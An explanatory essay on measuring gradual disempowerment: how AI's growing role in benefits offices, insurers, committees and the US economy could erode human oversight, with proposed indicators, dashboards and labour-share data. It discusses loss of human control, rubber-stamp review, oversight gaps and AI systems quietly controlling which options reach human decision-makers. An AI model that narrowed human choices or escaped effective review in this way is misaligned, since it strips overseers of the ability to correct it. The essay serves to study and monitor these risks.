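# How to Measure AI's Influence in Economic and Government Institutions Before Full Automation

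## What does it mean for an institution to lose human feedback?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any sudden takeover, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk deals with other dangers, such as people using AI as a weapon or an AI system suddenly acting against its makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) described the slower process in January, and a version of the paper appeared later that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

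Their argument turns on human feedback, meaning the ways in which people's choices, work, objections or refusals change what an institution does. (The phrase also names a method of training AI models, which is a different subject.)

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that governments and markets mostly produce what people want, though imperfectly, and that nothing guarantees they will continue to. Two kinds of feedback keep these institutions responsive to people. Explicit feedback is deliberate steering, such as voting, appealing, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit feedback is the influence people have, whether or not anyone intends it, because an institution needs their labour, taxes, purchases or cooperation.

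The paper's example is a cup of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply mostly out of self-interest. They serve the customer because the customer has money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. States have a similar reason to look after people. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes loses revenue if they stop being productive, and one that needs clerks and soldiers has to consider that they may refuse an order. The paper suggests that this implicit feedback may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it.

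AI could weaken both kinds. If machines can do the strikers' jobs, a strike costs the employer little. If the treasury draws its revenue from AI companies, it loses less by neglecting everyone else (states that live on oil income are the usual comparison). People may still have the right to vote and appeal, but some of the force of those rights came from institutions depending on people. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each choice can be sensible on its own. Companies that insist on close human review lose business to companies that don't, and ministries automate to save money.

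At the end of the process, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is harder to monitor because economic growth, crime figures and the speed of public services could all improve while it happens.

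A forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions are "fairly aligned" without showing it. The essay cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 US policy issues and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. This finding doesn't refute the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues, since weak influence can still get weaker, but it makes a decline harder to measure because there is no agreed starting value.

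### A benefits office, step by step

In a hypothetical public office that awards disability benefits, caseworkers at first read the files, talk to applicants, decide, and write the letters. The law sets the rules, but caseworkers have discretion in applying them. One caseworker notices that a question on the form trips up people with a particular illness, reads their answers generously, and complains to a manager until someone rewrites the form. The applicants have changed the form without voting on it or going to court.

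Now AI starts drafting the letters. Officials still make the decisions, so very little feedback is lost. Some may be lost because writing out the reasons for a refusal sometimes shows an official that the reasons are bad, and an official who is given a ready-made paragraph doesn't get that chance to notice.

Next the office has AI summarise each file and recommend a result. The official reads the summary instead of the applicant's own account, so anything the summary omits can no longer affect the decision unless the official opens the file. The official can still reject the recommendation, and most of the human influence over the result now depends on how often they do so and whether they do so in the right cases.

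The official then only signs what the AI system has decided. With hundreds of cases in the queue, a signature takes seconds. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, cites reports of officers approving the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, which they spent chiefly confirming one demographic characteristic. A benefits office is very different from a battlefield, but a heavy caseload also pushes caseworkers to approve decisions quickly. At this point the caseworker has lost discretion, and the ministry has lost a less visible form of feedback. It used to need officials to apply a new rule, and those who thought the rule cruel could argue, delay or refuse.

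Applicants can still appeal, but if the office later uses AI to sort and answer appeals too, and the experienced caseworkers have left, an appeal may never reach a person able to judge it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human review of such systems may also come to depend on more AI. Voters can still replace the minister, but the new minister has to give instructions to an office where few people understand how decisions are made.

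The organisation chart stays the same throughout. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human roles. People are "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and review overall performance. By these definitions, the signing official is always in the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which analyses these roles with European AI law in mind, argues that a person can hold that position and provide no oversight. To count as an overseer, someone has to be prepared for the job and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene.

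### Use, delegation, authority and dependence

People often run four things together when they talk about AI "taking over" an office like this one.

Use means that staff work with AI. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system to carry out, whether or not a person reviews the result. Everyone in an office can use AI even if the office has delegated nothing to it. An office where only two technicians use the software can delegate far more than one where everyone drafts letters with it.

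Authority concerns who can decide a case and ensure the decision is carried out. Someone can hold this authority formally without having it in practice. AI influence is the extent to which AI output determines the institution's decisions, regardless of who signs them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which classifies the routes to civilisational catastrophe, describes the extreme case, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

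An institution depends on an AI system to the extent that it would be hard to stop using it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes an organisation that buys an expensive AI system to serve certain goals and is then reluctant to change those goals because replacing the system would cost too much. Skills matter as much as money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that delegation erodes human capacity, and that people who have lost this capacity can no longer contest what the machine does. This is a hypothesis, since the paper concerns an imagined world around 2049. Still, it's easy to picture a benefits office where nobody has decided a case unaided for five years, and where switching off the system would stop next month's payments.

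These four can change independently. An office might delegate nearly every decision to AI but keep its authority, because its staff audit the results, overturn bad ones and could do the work without AI. Another might have a person decide every case but depend completely on AI summaries. Both offices would give the same answer to a survey that asks whether an organisation "uses AI".

Delegation is also not a loss in itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the Kulveit paper, argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI that truly serves them could increase their effective control. That seems right, but it depends entirely on the AI truly serving them, and somebody has to be able to check that it still does.

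### Control as a loop

A definition of control helps explain what such a check involves. Chin and colleagues, who complain that papers on "loss of control" rarely define the term, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing gathers information about the world, decision-making picks a response, and intervention carries it out. Sensing then picks up the effects, and the loop repeats. A thermostat uses this kind of loop to control a room's temperature, and a parliament uses a slower one to govern a country.

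Each function can fail while the other two keep working. Their example of bad sensing is a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app, and so cuts services for elderly passengers who don't have it. In the benefits office, sensing fails when summaries leave out what applicants meant to say, or when managers track processing times but never learn how many rightful claims the system refused. Decision-making fails when officials see the errors but stick to the procedure. Intervention fails when a correction arrives after the applicant has lost a home, or when only the software supplier can make the change.

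The paper makes two further points that matter for measurement. First, control always belongs to someone, at some level. A ministry may be firmly in control of its budget while applicants have lost all control over their own cases. Second, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. The paper's examples include the Dutch cases in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud, where no machine was seeking power.

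The paper also borrows from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms, the idea that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are ways for things to go wrong. Only the responses it will actually use count, and these may be far fewer than the ones it has. If the official who signs decisions has the legal power to reject any of them but never does, that power adds nothing to the office's ability to correct itself.

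*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. The paper applies the term to companies that use AI to develop AI, but it fits any institution. It distinguishes this gap from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and tools available, because an organisation can have capacity and not use it in order to save money.

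Suppose ten officials each work 35 hours a week and a proper check takes fifteen minutes, so they can check 1,400 decisions a week. The AI system makes 5,000, and the officials check only 900 because managers have given them other duties. If every decision needs checking, the gap is 4,100. If only the riskiest 1,000 need it, and the officials check 900 of those, the gap is 100. The two gaps differ because of a judgement about which decisions need checking. Chan and colleagues recognise this, so they concentrate on changes in the need for oversight to avoid arguing over the right absolute level.

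Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, can free staff to check work, and may make fewer errors than people. But they also produce more output per hour, sometimes in forms that are harder to follow, while the people who might have caught the errors lose practice or lose their jobs.

### Would people really let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the Kulveit argument and a related account of accumulating AI risks as examples of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts. According to Jedlička, feedback in both accounts only makes things worse, with nothing to counteract it, and the public passively watches its own displacement. Yet English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters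 made rules on AI a strike demand in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI so differently that a single worldwide slide looks unlikely, and Jedlička expects branching paths, some of them violent.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and organise to stop it, and they say this might fail because companies enriched by automation can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. But they spend little time on conflict, and Jedlička is right that the process they describe runs more smoothly than most history.

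The best available reply is Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, which predates the critique. It describes a pattern in conversations about the risk. When people are told that workers may lose their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop needing people, they answer that democratic culture will hold it to account. When told that culture may drift too, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but each relies on a system that is losing its need for people at the same time as the others.

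The reply has force against Jedlička's examples. Strikes and riots work partly because someone needs the strikers back, and every precedent comes from a world in which machines still needed people to run them. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. But the reply doesn't address timing. People may mobilise early, out of fear of what is coming, while refusal still hurts their employers and governments. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a point at which anticipation of advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

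If Kulveit and colleagues are right, objections should change institutions less and less as AI takes over the work, even if people object more loudly. If Jedlička is right, resistance should keep changing where and how institutions deploy AI. Counting protests won't show which view is right, so someone has to record what institutions did after people objected.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, doubting that everyone would lose influence unless the AI systems themselves fail to serve their owners. It argues that people will own the capital, and that a few executives, officials and shareholders would presumably notice their own displacement and prevent it. Power would then more likely become concentrated in a few hands. The difference may be slight for a benefits applicant, but a measure of "human influence" could stay high while most humans have none, so a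 useful measure has to specify whose influence it covers.

### Why the middle of the process is the time to measure

One possibility in the same notes is to wait, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and to respond better than they could today, perhaps with AI's help. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the Kulveit paper, gave a discouraging precedent in an interview that Wilbin presented. He said that aristocrats could see new wealth arising around them and mostly failed to share in it, and that kings with absolute power ended up as figureheads. English kings, however, lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution, which is closer to Jedlička's picture than to a quiet, gradual loss. Their case still suggests that seeing a change coming isn't enough to stop it.

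Waiting also assumes that someone will notice human control declining. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease so subtly that nobody detects it before people have ceded authority. The paper calls for research on how to tell helpful assistance from displacement and how to find the thresholds past which human influence is badly compromised.

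That research needs a baseline, and one is still available. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. While this lasts, some benefits offices will still decide cases by hand, and a ministry can give the same files to them and to offices that use AI, then compare the results. Applicants can still object and reach an official who understands the file, so the ministry can check whether objections change anything. An office can also still suspend its AI system for a month to find out whether the staff can cope without it.

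Whether people can regain lost influence matters most for the larger hypothesis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the phrase "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. If a measurement shows low human influence while those means exist, the situation is bad but people can still repair it. The means can disappear without changing any published figure, for instance when the last caseworkers who decided files unaided retire and the office doesn't train replacements.

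## Which indicators have been proposed?

No widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how AI erodes human decision-making, according to Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Many indicators have been proposed, but those with data mostly count how many people or companies use AI.

### The list in the original paper

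Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, politics and culture. Their economic measures add to the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. They include AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount that AI systems spend unsupervised. The political measures include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal and policy work, and whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The cultural measures include how much widely consumed content AI produces and how common close relationships with AI have become. Such cultural changes affect institutions mainly by changing what voters and customers ask for.

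AI's share of GDP would be hard to calculate. National accounts divide income mostly between workers and owners of capital, with no separate line for AI, so a statistician would have to decide how much of a bank's profit to credit to its software. Even a good estimate would measure the income AI generates, which may have little to do with how much it controls. A company could earn billions from drawing tools that artists direct closely, while a cheap model decides which patients a hospital sees first.

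The fraction of major decisions made mainly by AI is a more direct measure of influence, but somebody has to list a company's decisions, pick out the major ones and define "mainly". Suppose an AI system cuts forty possible factory sites to three and the board picks one. The minutes will record a human decision, although the system eliminated thirty-seven of the options. Asking about each part of the process separately helps. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, distinguish delegating work, delegating the review of that work and delegating decisions. Chan and colleagues would ask AI developers how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how much people oversee it.

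An advantage of unsupervised spending as an indicator is that payments leave records, though a bank record rarely shows whether a person chose the purchase. Suppose a manager gives an AI purchasing system a limit of $50,000 a month and it places 400 orders without asking. All of that spending is unsupervised if each order is judged separately, but none of it is if setting the budget counts as supervision. A workable approach might be to count any purchase that no person looked at, and to report separately how large the limits are and how often managers lower them.

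Legislative complexity is meant as a rough proxy for whether people can still understand the law. Researchers can calculate it from old statutes, which provides decades of historical data that few of the other measures have. But tax law became complicated without AI, and AI could just as well draft shorter laws or explain long ones to voters. A sudden rise would be weak evidence on its own that people had lost influence, but it would be a reason to ask legislators whether they can explain what they passed.

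Kulveit and colleagues also want indicators of how AI's influence in one system affects people's influence in another. AI in lobbying is one example. Counting the AI systems that lobbyists use would miss much of the effect because, as *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* points out, people are already turning economic interest in AI into political influence by ordinary means. A better indicator would track AI companies' political spending and what happens to the bills they oppose, whether people or AI systems do the lobbying.

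### Review, override and appeal

In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) propose measures that apply to individual decisions. They place integration, where AI is part of recurring work that people still direct, between use and delegation. They note that published adoption statistics mainly measure use and only partly measure integration.

One proposal lists nine indicators of the capacity to override, audit and contest decisions. Three concern records and responsibility: how complete the audit logs are, whether the model's documentation is available, and how clearly liability is assigned. Two measure technical failures: how often automated rules fail, and how long the connections between software systems are down. This downtime may reflect engineering more than human control. The other four concern human review and appeal: the share of AI-assisted decisions that a person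 reviews, how often reviewers override the AI, whether people can appeal, and how often automated decisions are reversed.

Gondauri and Batiashvili do not collect data on any of the nine indicators, because no global dataset contains them. They represent human judgement in their study with a World Economic Forum projection of jobs created and lost, which they acknowledge does not directly measure people's capacity for oversight. They expect the missing data to come from sectors such as finance, healthcare administration and public procurement, where operations already generate logs of errors and exceptions.

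The share of decisions reviewed would be 100% in the benefits office where an official, whom Gondauri and Batiashvili would call a "symbolic approver", signs everything in seconds. A low override rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is paying attention, while a high one could mean that reviewers are careful or that the AI is bad. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends looking at correction rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers take, their training, and a qualitative review of cases.

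It similarly argues that a fall in appeals could mean either that decisions have improved or that applicants have given up, since people may not know how to object or may fear being penalised for it. Its alternatives include testing whether people can use the procedure and tracking how long appeals take, how often they succeed, whether the same problem recurs, and whether a different person re-examines the case.

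*Minimal Oversight* (2026) offers one way to resolve the ambiguity in override rates. It compares the AI's success rate before and after human correction to measure how much the human check adds.

### Two insurers with the same adoption rate

Two hypothetical insurers each handle 10,000 claims a month. Both run every claim through AI and have a person approve every result, so both report 100% adoption and 100% human review. At each company, the AI gets 800 claims wrong and reviewers change 500 of its recommendations, an override rate of 5%.

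At the first insurer, reviewers investigate claims that seem odd. Of their 500 changes, 480 fix a mistake and 20 make a correct recommendation wrong. That leaves 340 wrong decisions and raises the success rate from 92% to 96.6%. At the second insurer, managers have read that 5% is a healthy override rate and made it a target. Reviewers meet it by changing whatever looks borderline, and their changes fix 250 mistakes but introduce another 250. The company still sends out 800 wrong decisions, so its success rate stays at 92%.

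To calculate these rates, someone has to determine the right answers independently. If a company treats its reviewers' final decisions as correct, the success rate after review is always 100%. Both insurers would have to pay experienced staff to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's decision.

Accuracy is only part of control. The two insurers would get the same score on an adoption survey, but people at the first have more control over claims. Its claims director can change a payout rule within a day, appeals go to someone new to the case, and staff settle 300 claims a month by hand to stay in practice. The second insurer has to ask its software supplier to change a rule, sends appeals back through the same AI system, and employs nobody who has recently settled a claim unaided.

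Few companies could answer such detailed questions without changing what they record. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, calls for a "delegation registry", a running list of what the team has delegated, with how much autonomy, why and with what results. The team would also log review times, error rates and false acceptance rates, which measure how often reviewers approve bad output. Because organisations under pressure to produce tend to delegate more over time, the team would also have to be able to hand any task back to a person easily.

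### Who could settle a disagreement

Moon and Boudreaux focus on who holds the power to decide, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine an outcome regardless of what everyone else wants, and minimal if it would stop being decisive if any member left. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and whether people or AI systems belong to them.

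In a loan committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If the bank gives two of the seats to AI systems, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. The AI systems can't yet approve a loan by themselves, because every coalition of three needs at least one person. Once the bank gives them a third seat, they can, and the two remaining people can no longer block anything the AI systems agree on. A chart of AI's share of the seats would show a rise from 0% to 40% to 60%, from which it would be hard to tell that people lost their veto all at once at the last step.

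Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, the bank would remove people from the committee. The route they call AI agenda control is harder to see because AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. All five members might be human while an AI system chose which applications they saw, and someone who counted only votes would miss the change.

Their model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so a coalition's size means little unless its members are known.

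A practical obstacle is that real coalitions can differ from official ones. The benefits office's rules make the signing official decisive, but only a record of what happens when the official disagrees with the AI could show whether this is true in practice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux suggests simpler trends to watch: how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

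The table sorts the main proposals by what they capture.

| What it captures | Indicator | Data needed | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of companies using AI | Surveys with stable definitions | Yes, but definitions differ between surveys |
| Use | AI's share of GDP | An agreed way to credit income to AI | No standard measure |
| Delegation | Share of major decisions AI mainly makes | A list of decisions and AI's part in each | Scattered disclosures and proxies |
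| Delegation | Unsupervised AI spending | Payments marked with who chose them | No common public series |
| Authority | Membership of the smallest group that can settle a matter | Formal rules, plus what happens when people and AI disagree | Rules are often available; records of behaviour are much rarer |
| Effectiveness of checks | Success rate before and after human correction | Independent decisions on a random sample | Only where an institution runs the test |
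| Effectiveness of checks | Override rate, with reasons and review time | Logs of each review | No global dataset |
| Responsiveness to people | Appeal success, with a new person re-examining the case | Appeal records linked to AI use, and tests of access | Some appeal records; the link to AI is usually missing |
| Responsiveness to people | Whether democratic choices change outcomes | Public preferences matched to later policy | Studies of past policy; no standard series on AI's effect |
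| Reversibility | Time and staff needed to resume work without AI | Trial suspensions and records of skills | No common dataset |

### What the public dashboards show

Several websites try to summarize AI's influence on a single page. *Tracking AI Influence* focuses on gradual disempowerment and promises metrics on AI's influence over important functions of society. It has space for three "key indicators" above a news feed, but its introduction doesn't define them or explain how to interpret changes in them.

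The *AI Delegation Curve*, an index by thinkwright, publishes its data and formulas. It covers nine domains, including content moderation, lending, recruitment and medical diagnosis, but not public administration. For each domain, thinkwright converts various figures to a scale of 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average, then averages the domain scores to get the index. In the second quarter of 2026 the index stood at 45.8, up 8.1 points since 2025 and in the band labelled "Elevated".

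The index's inputs include both direct evidence of automated work and surveys of who has adopted AI, so its score is not literally a percentage of decisions, as the project's longer documentation explains. The short description is wrong to say that it tracks "what percentage of consequential decisions are delegated to AI". Counts are also scaled against an arbitrary ceiling, so 1,000 approved medical devices would score 50 if the ceiling were 2,000 and 100 if it were 1,000. The index may be useful for following trends in its inputs, but a score of 45.8 can't show whether reviewers in any of those domains still catch mistakes.

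Even when every input is sound, a country's rank can depend on how an index averages its scores. Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues, in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, built a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to AI-assisted erosion of democracy, using 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 others. New Zealand ranks 10th by the ordinary average of its five component scores and 19th by the geometric mean, which penalises a country more heavily for one weak component. For example, a country that scores 90 on four components and 30 on the fifth has a higher ordinary average than one that scores 76 on all five (78 to 76), but a lower geometric mean (72 to 76).

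The choice between them depends on whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. For human control it often wouldn't, because excellent audit logs do little for an applicant who cannot appeal. Snell and colleagues also acknowledge that their index leaves out AI inside the executive branch, which would include the benefits office.

Other indexes have narrower uses than their names suggest. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a measure of differences in power among those who shape AI, not of whether people control what AI decides. AI generates all of the scores on *AI Dominance Monitor*, according to its notice, so they aren't independent evidence about AI's influence.

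### What would count as serving people?

Kulveit and colleagues point out that many of the systems they want to monitor have no external reference point for how well they serve people. Anyone judging whether an economy serves people has to rely on prices, opinion polls and election results, and AI may be shaping all of these. For example, if AI-written news persuades people that a service is good, satisfaction scores will rise even if the service hasn't improved.

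Disempowerment is easier to measure in individuals than in institutions. *Who's in Charge?* studies conversations with AI assistants, partly because individual disempowerment is tractable to investigate. One sign it looks for is inaccurate beliefs about reality, which researchers can often check against the facts. They have no comparable set of facts to settle whether a parliament has become less faithful to its voters.

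Researchers can measure whether institutions respond to people without first agreeing on what a good society looks like. They can check whether a successful appeal changes how an office treats the next similar case, or whether a company changes a product after customers complain. Repeating these checks each year would reveal a decline in responsiveness even if nobody agreed on the right starting level. But an institution can respond readily to requests it encouraged, or respond to some groups and ignore others, so these measures would supplement a judgement about people's interests without replacing it.

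Kulveit and colleagues also pose three research questions: how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, where the critical thresholds lie, and how to measure whether interventions work. The first question applies to almost every row of the table. For example, if AI drafts 90% of a benefits office's letters, that figure doesn't show whether caseworkers have more time to talk to applicants or the ministry has dismissed most of the caseworkers.

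*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, makes this complaint about many proposed metrics and suggests also interviewing the people who use the AI and asking whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can use a tool to make the picture they have in mind has more power over the result than one who keeps generating pictures until a good one turns up. People also need to understand the controls they have, and the post gives the example of a remote control for the universe whose buttons nobody has explained. Another suggestion is to send reviewers examples they ought to flag and see whether they do. A commenter warns that such tests miss institutions that identify a failure correctly but, for fear of liability, respond slowly or not at all.

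People's own reports of AI's influence are useful but can mislead. Boudreaux feels that AI has increased his agency because he can now write apps and build simulations. He also worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model suggests, so he writes down his own ideas before asking and sometimes treats convenience as a warning sign. If an interviewer asked him only whether AI had made him more capable, he would say yes. Finding out how much of the result was still his would require a further test, such as comparing his first ideas with what he finally adopted.

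## How much of the economy's income and spending still passes through people?

Kulveit and colleagues start their economic argument from two US figures. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People do most of the work and choose most of what gets bought, so companies have to take account of them as both workers and customers. National accounts, the statistics governments use to calculate GDP, provide updated figures like these every quarter, so they are the easiest place to look for a change. They record who receives money and what kind of spending it pays for, but not who made the decisions.

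### Two versions of the labour share

The labour share is a simple ratio:

labour share = pay for work, including benefits ÷ total income

The simplest official measure divides employee compensation (wages and benefits) by gross domestic income, the total people and companies earn from producing goods and services in a country. US employees received 49.6% of that income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Their share for all of 2026 is on course to be the first annual figure below half since records began in 1929.

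Employee compensation was 53.3% of gross domestic income in 2018, 54.6% in 2020 and 52.2% in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2023). For 2025, the Bureau's *Gross Domestic Income* (2026) gives employee compensation of $15.75 trillion, which is about 51% of the $30.76 trillion GDP in FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. GDP and gross domestic income are equal in theory but differ slightly in practice. The fall to 49.6% is 5.0 points when measured from 2020, the pandemic year, and 3.7 points from 2018. With total income at roughly $33 trillion, 3.7 points equal about $1.2 trillion a year.

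Employees as a group are receiving more money, but profits have grown much faster. A 49.6% share of $33 trillion is about $16.4 trillion, 4% more than employees received in 2025 before adjusting for inflation. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reported that corporate earnings rose 23% in a year while GDP rose 6% in current dollars. Those rates imply that earnings were about 11.5% of GDP a year earlier.

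The other official version covers nonfarm businesses, which leaves out government. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This version also counts the work of self-employed people, whose income is partly pay and partly a return on their tools and business. They don't receive the two parts separately, so statisticians estimate the split, commonly by assuming that self-employed people earn the same hourly rate as employees.

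A self-employed plumber might earn $90,000 from 2,000 hours of work. If statisticians value his hours at the average employee wage of $30, they credit $60,000 to labour and $30,000 to capital. A measure that counts only employee compensation credits nothing to labour. If he then incorporates and pays himself a $50,000 salary, employee compensation rises by $50,000, although he does the same work for the same customers. A change in how people organise their businesses can therefore change the labour share even when the need for their work stays the same.

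News reports often mix up versions of the labor share. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) gives 52.8% for the second quarter as workers' share of "national income", but that is the business-sector figure. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from yet another dataset. Comparing it with 49.6% would suggest a fall of more than ten points, but much of that difference comes from the change of definition.

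Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Where many families farm their own land, employee compensation can be a small share of national income even though nearly everyone works for a living. It is safer to compare each country with its own past, using a single definition, than to rank countries by the size of this share.

Both measures use gross income, which is counted before subtracting depreciation, the value equipment loses as it wears out or goes out of date. This could distort the measures more as AI use grows, because AI servers go out of date quickly. Suppose a company generates $100 million of income, pays $50 million in wages and loses $10 million to depreciation. It then buys servers, which raise its income to $110 million and its depreciation to $20 million, while wages stay the same. The labour share falls from 50% to 45.5%, but the owners still have $40 million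 left after depreciation. Publishing labour's share of net income alongside its share of gross income would separate this effect from a real shift towards owners.

### How much of the fall could AI explain?

Most of the decline in workers' share of income came too early for generative AI to have caused it. According to EconoTimes's summary of a November speech by the Federal Reserve's Barr, the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the business-sector share, which peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has stayed mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Generative AI might explain some of the 2.6 points that employees lost between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, but other causes contributed to that drop too.

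Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes of the decline. Economists also point to market power, because a company with few rivals can raise its prices without raising pay. These causes affect human influence differently, and only automation reduces the need for human work. When a company moves an assembly line abroad, its home country's labour share may fall, but the company still depends on workers in another country. Weaker unions reduce workers' influence, but this can happen without any automation.

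The latest US figures don't look like mass replacement of workers. In the third quarter, nonfarm businesses increased output at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked stayed the same, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the past year, hours rose by 0.2% and pay per hour rose by 0.7% after inflation. The value of what businesses sold grew faster than what they paid workers, and the labour share is at a record low. An employer in that position would still lose a great deal from a strike, because it uses about as much human time as before. A rise in hours in some jobs could, however, be hiding a fall in others.

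AI could still be holding wages down, since the threat of replacement weakens workers' bargaining position before anyone loses a job. It could also lower the labour share without replacing any workers, because companies that sell chips and data-centre equipment can earn very high profits during an investment boom, even if the AI systems turn out to be useless.

Moving factory work abroad looks like a weak explanation for the past year's fall in labour's share. In US manufacturing, labour costs per unit of output rose 5.2%, whereas across all nonfinancial corporations they fell 0.8% and profit per unit rose 18.7%. Unless factory prices rose even faster than factory labour costs, the fall in labour's share happened outside manufacturing. Offshoring may still explain much of the fall in the 2000s.

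The national figure can't separate AI's effect from that of changes in bargaining power. To do that, economists would have to compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times and track hours, pay and profits at each. If the early adopters cut hours and kept their output, AI would be replacing work. If hours held steady while pay lagged, bargaining power would be the likelier explanation.

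### What households buy

Household consumption was $22.3 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). That is about 68% of GDP, close to the 70% that Kulveit and colleagues take as normal. Consumption grew by 6.1% over the year, about as fast as the whole economy. Consumers' share of spending has therefore stayed steady, while workers' share of income has fallen.

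Household consumption can diverge from labour's share of income for a long time because people also spend dividends, benefits, savings and borrowed money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a falling labour share will eventually reduce households' purchasing power unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Consumption would then be a late indicator, falling only after people had lost much of their bargaining power at work.

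Consumption also counts dollars rather than people, so the total wouldn't change if the richest tenth of households spent more and everyone else cut back by the same amount. It includes things that nobody shops for, such as the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, and medical care that insurers or the government pay for. And the same groceries add the same amount to consumption whether a family chooses them itself or lets an AI system choose them.

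Business investment deserves as much attention, because Kulveit and colleagues describe an end state in which almost all economic activity serves AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure, and little serves people. After inflation, business investment grew 6.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while household consumption grew 2.3%, according to FRED. In an October forecast published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the Conference Board, a business research group, expects AI-related investment to play a larger part in sustaining growth while household demand stays below trend.

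This is still far from an economy that runs for machines. Data centre owners expect to earn back their spending from companies that mostly sell to people. This would change if investment kept outpacing consumption for years and the data centres' customers were increasingly other AI systems. Consumption and investment totals wouldn't show who those customers are, so somebody would have to ask the owners.

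### Working out AI's share of GDP

A first estimate of AI's share of GDP is the leading AI laboratories' annual sales divided by GDP. If they sell $100 billion of services a year, their share of the US GDP of $33 trillion is 0.3%. They would need sales of $3.3 trillion to reach 10%.

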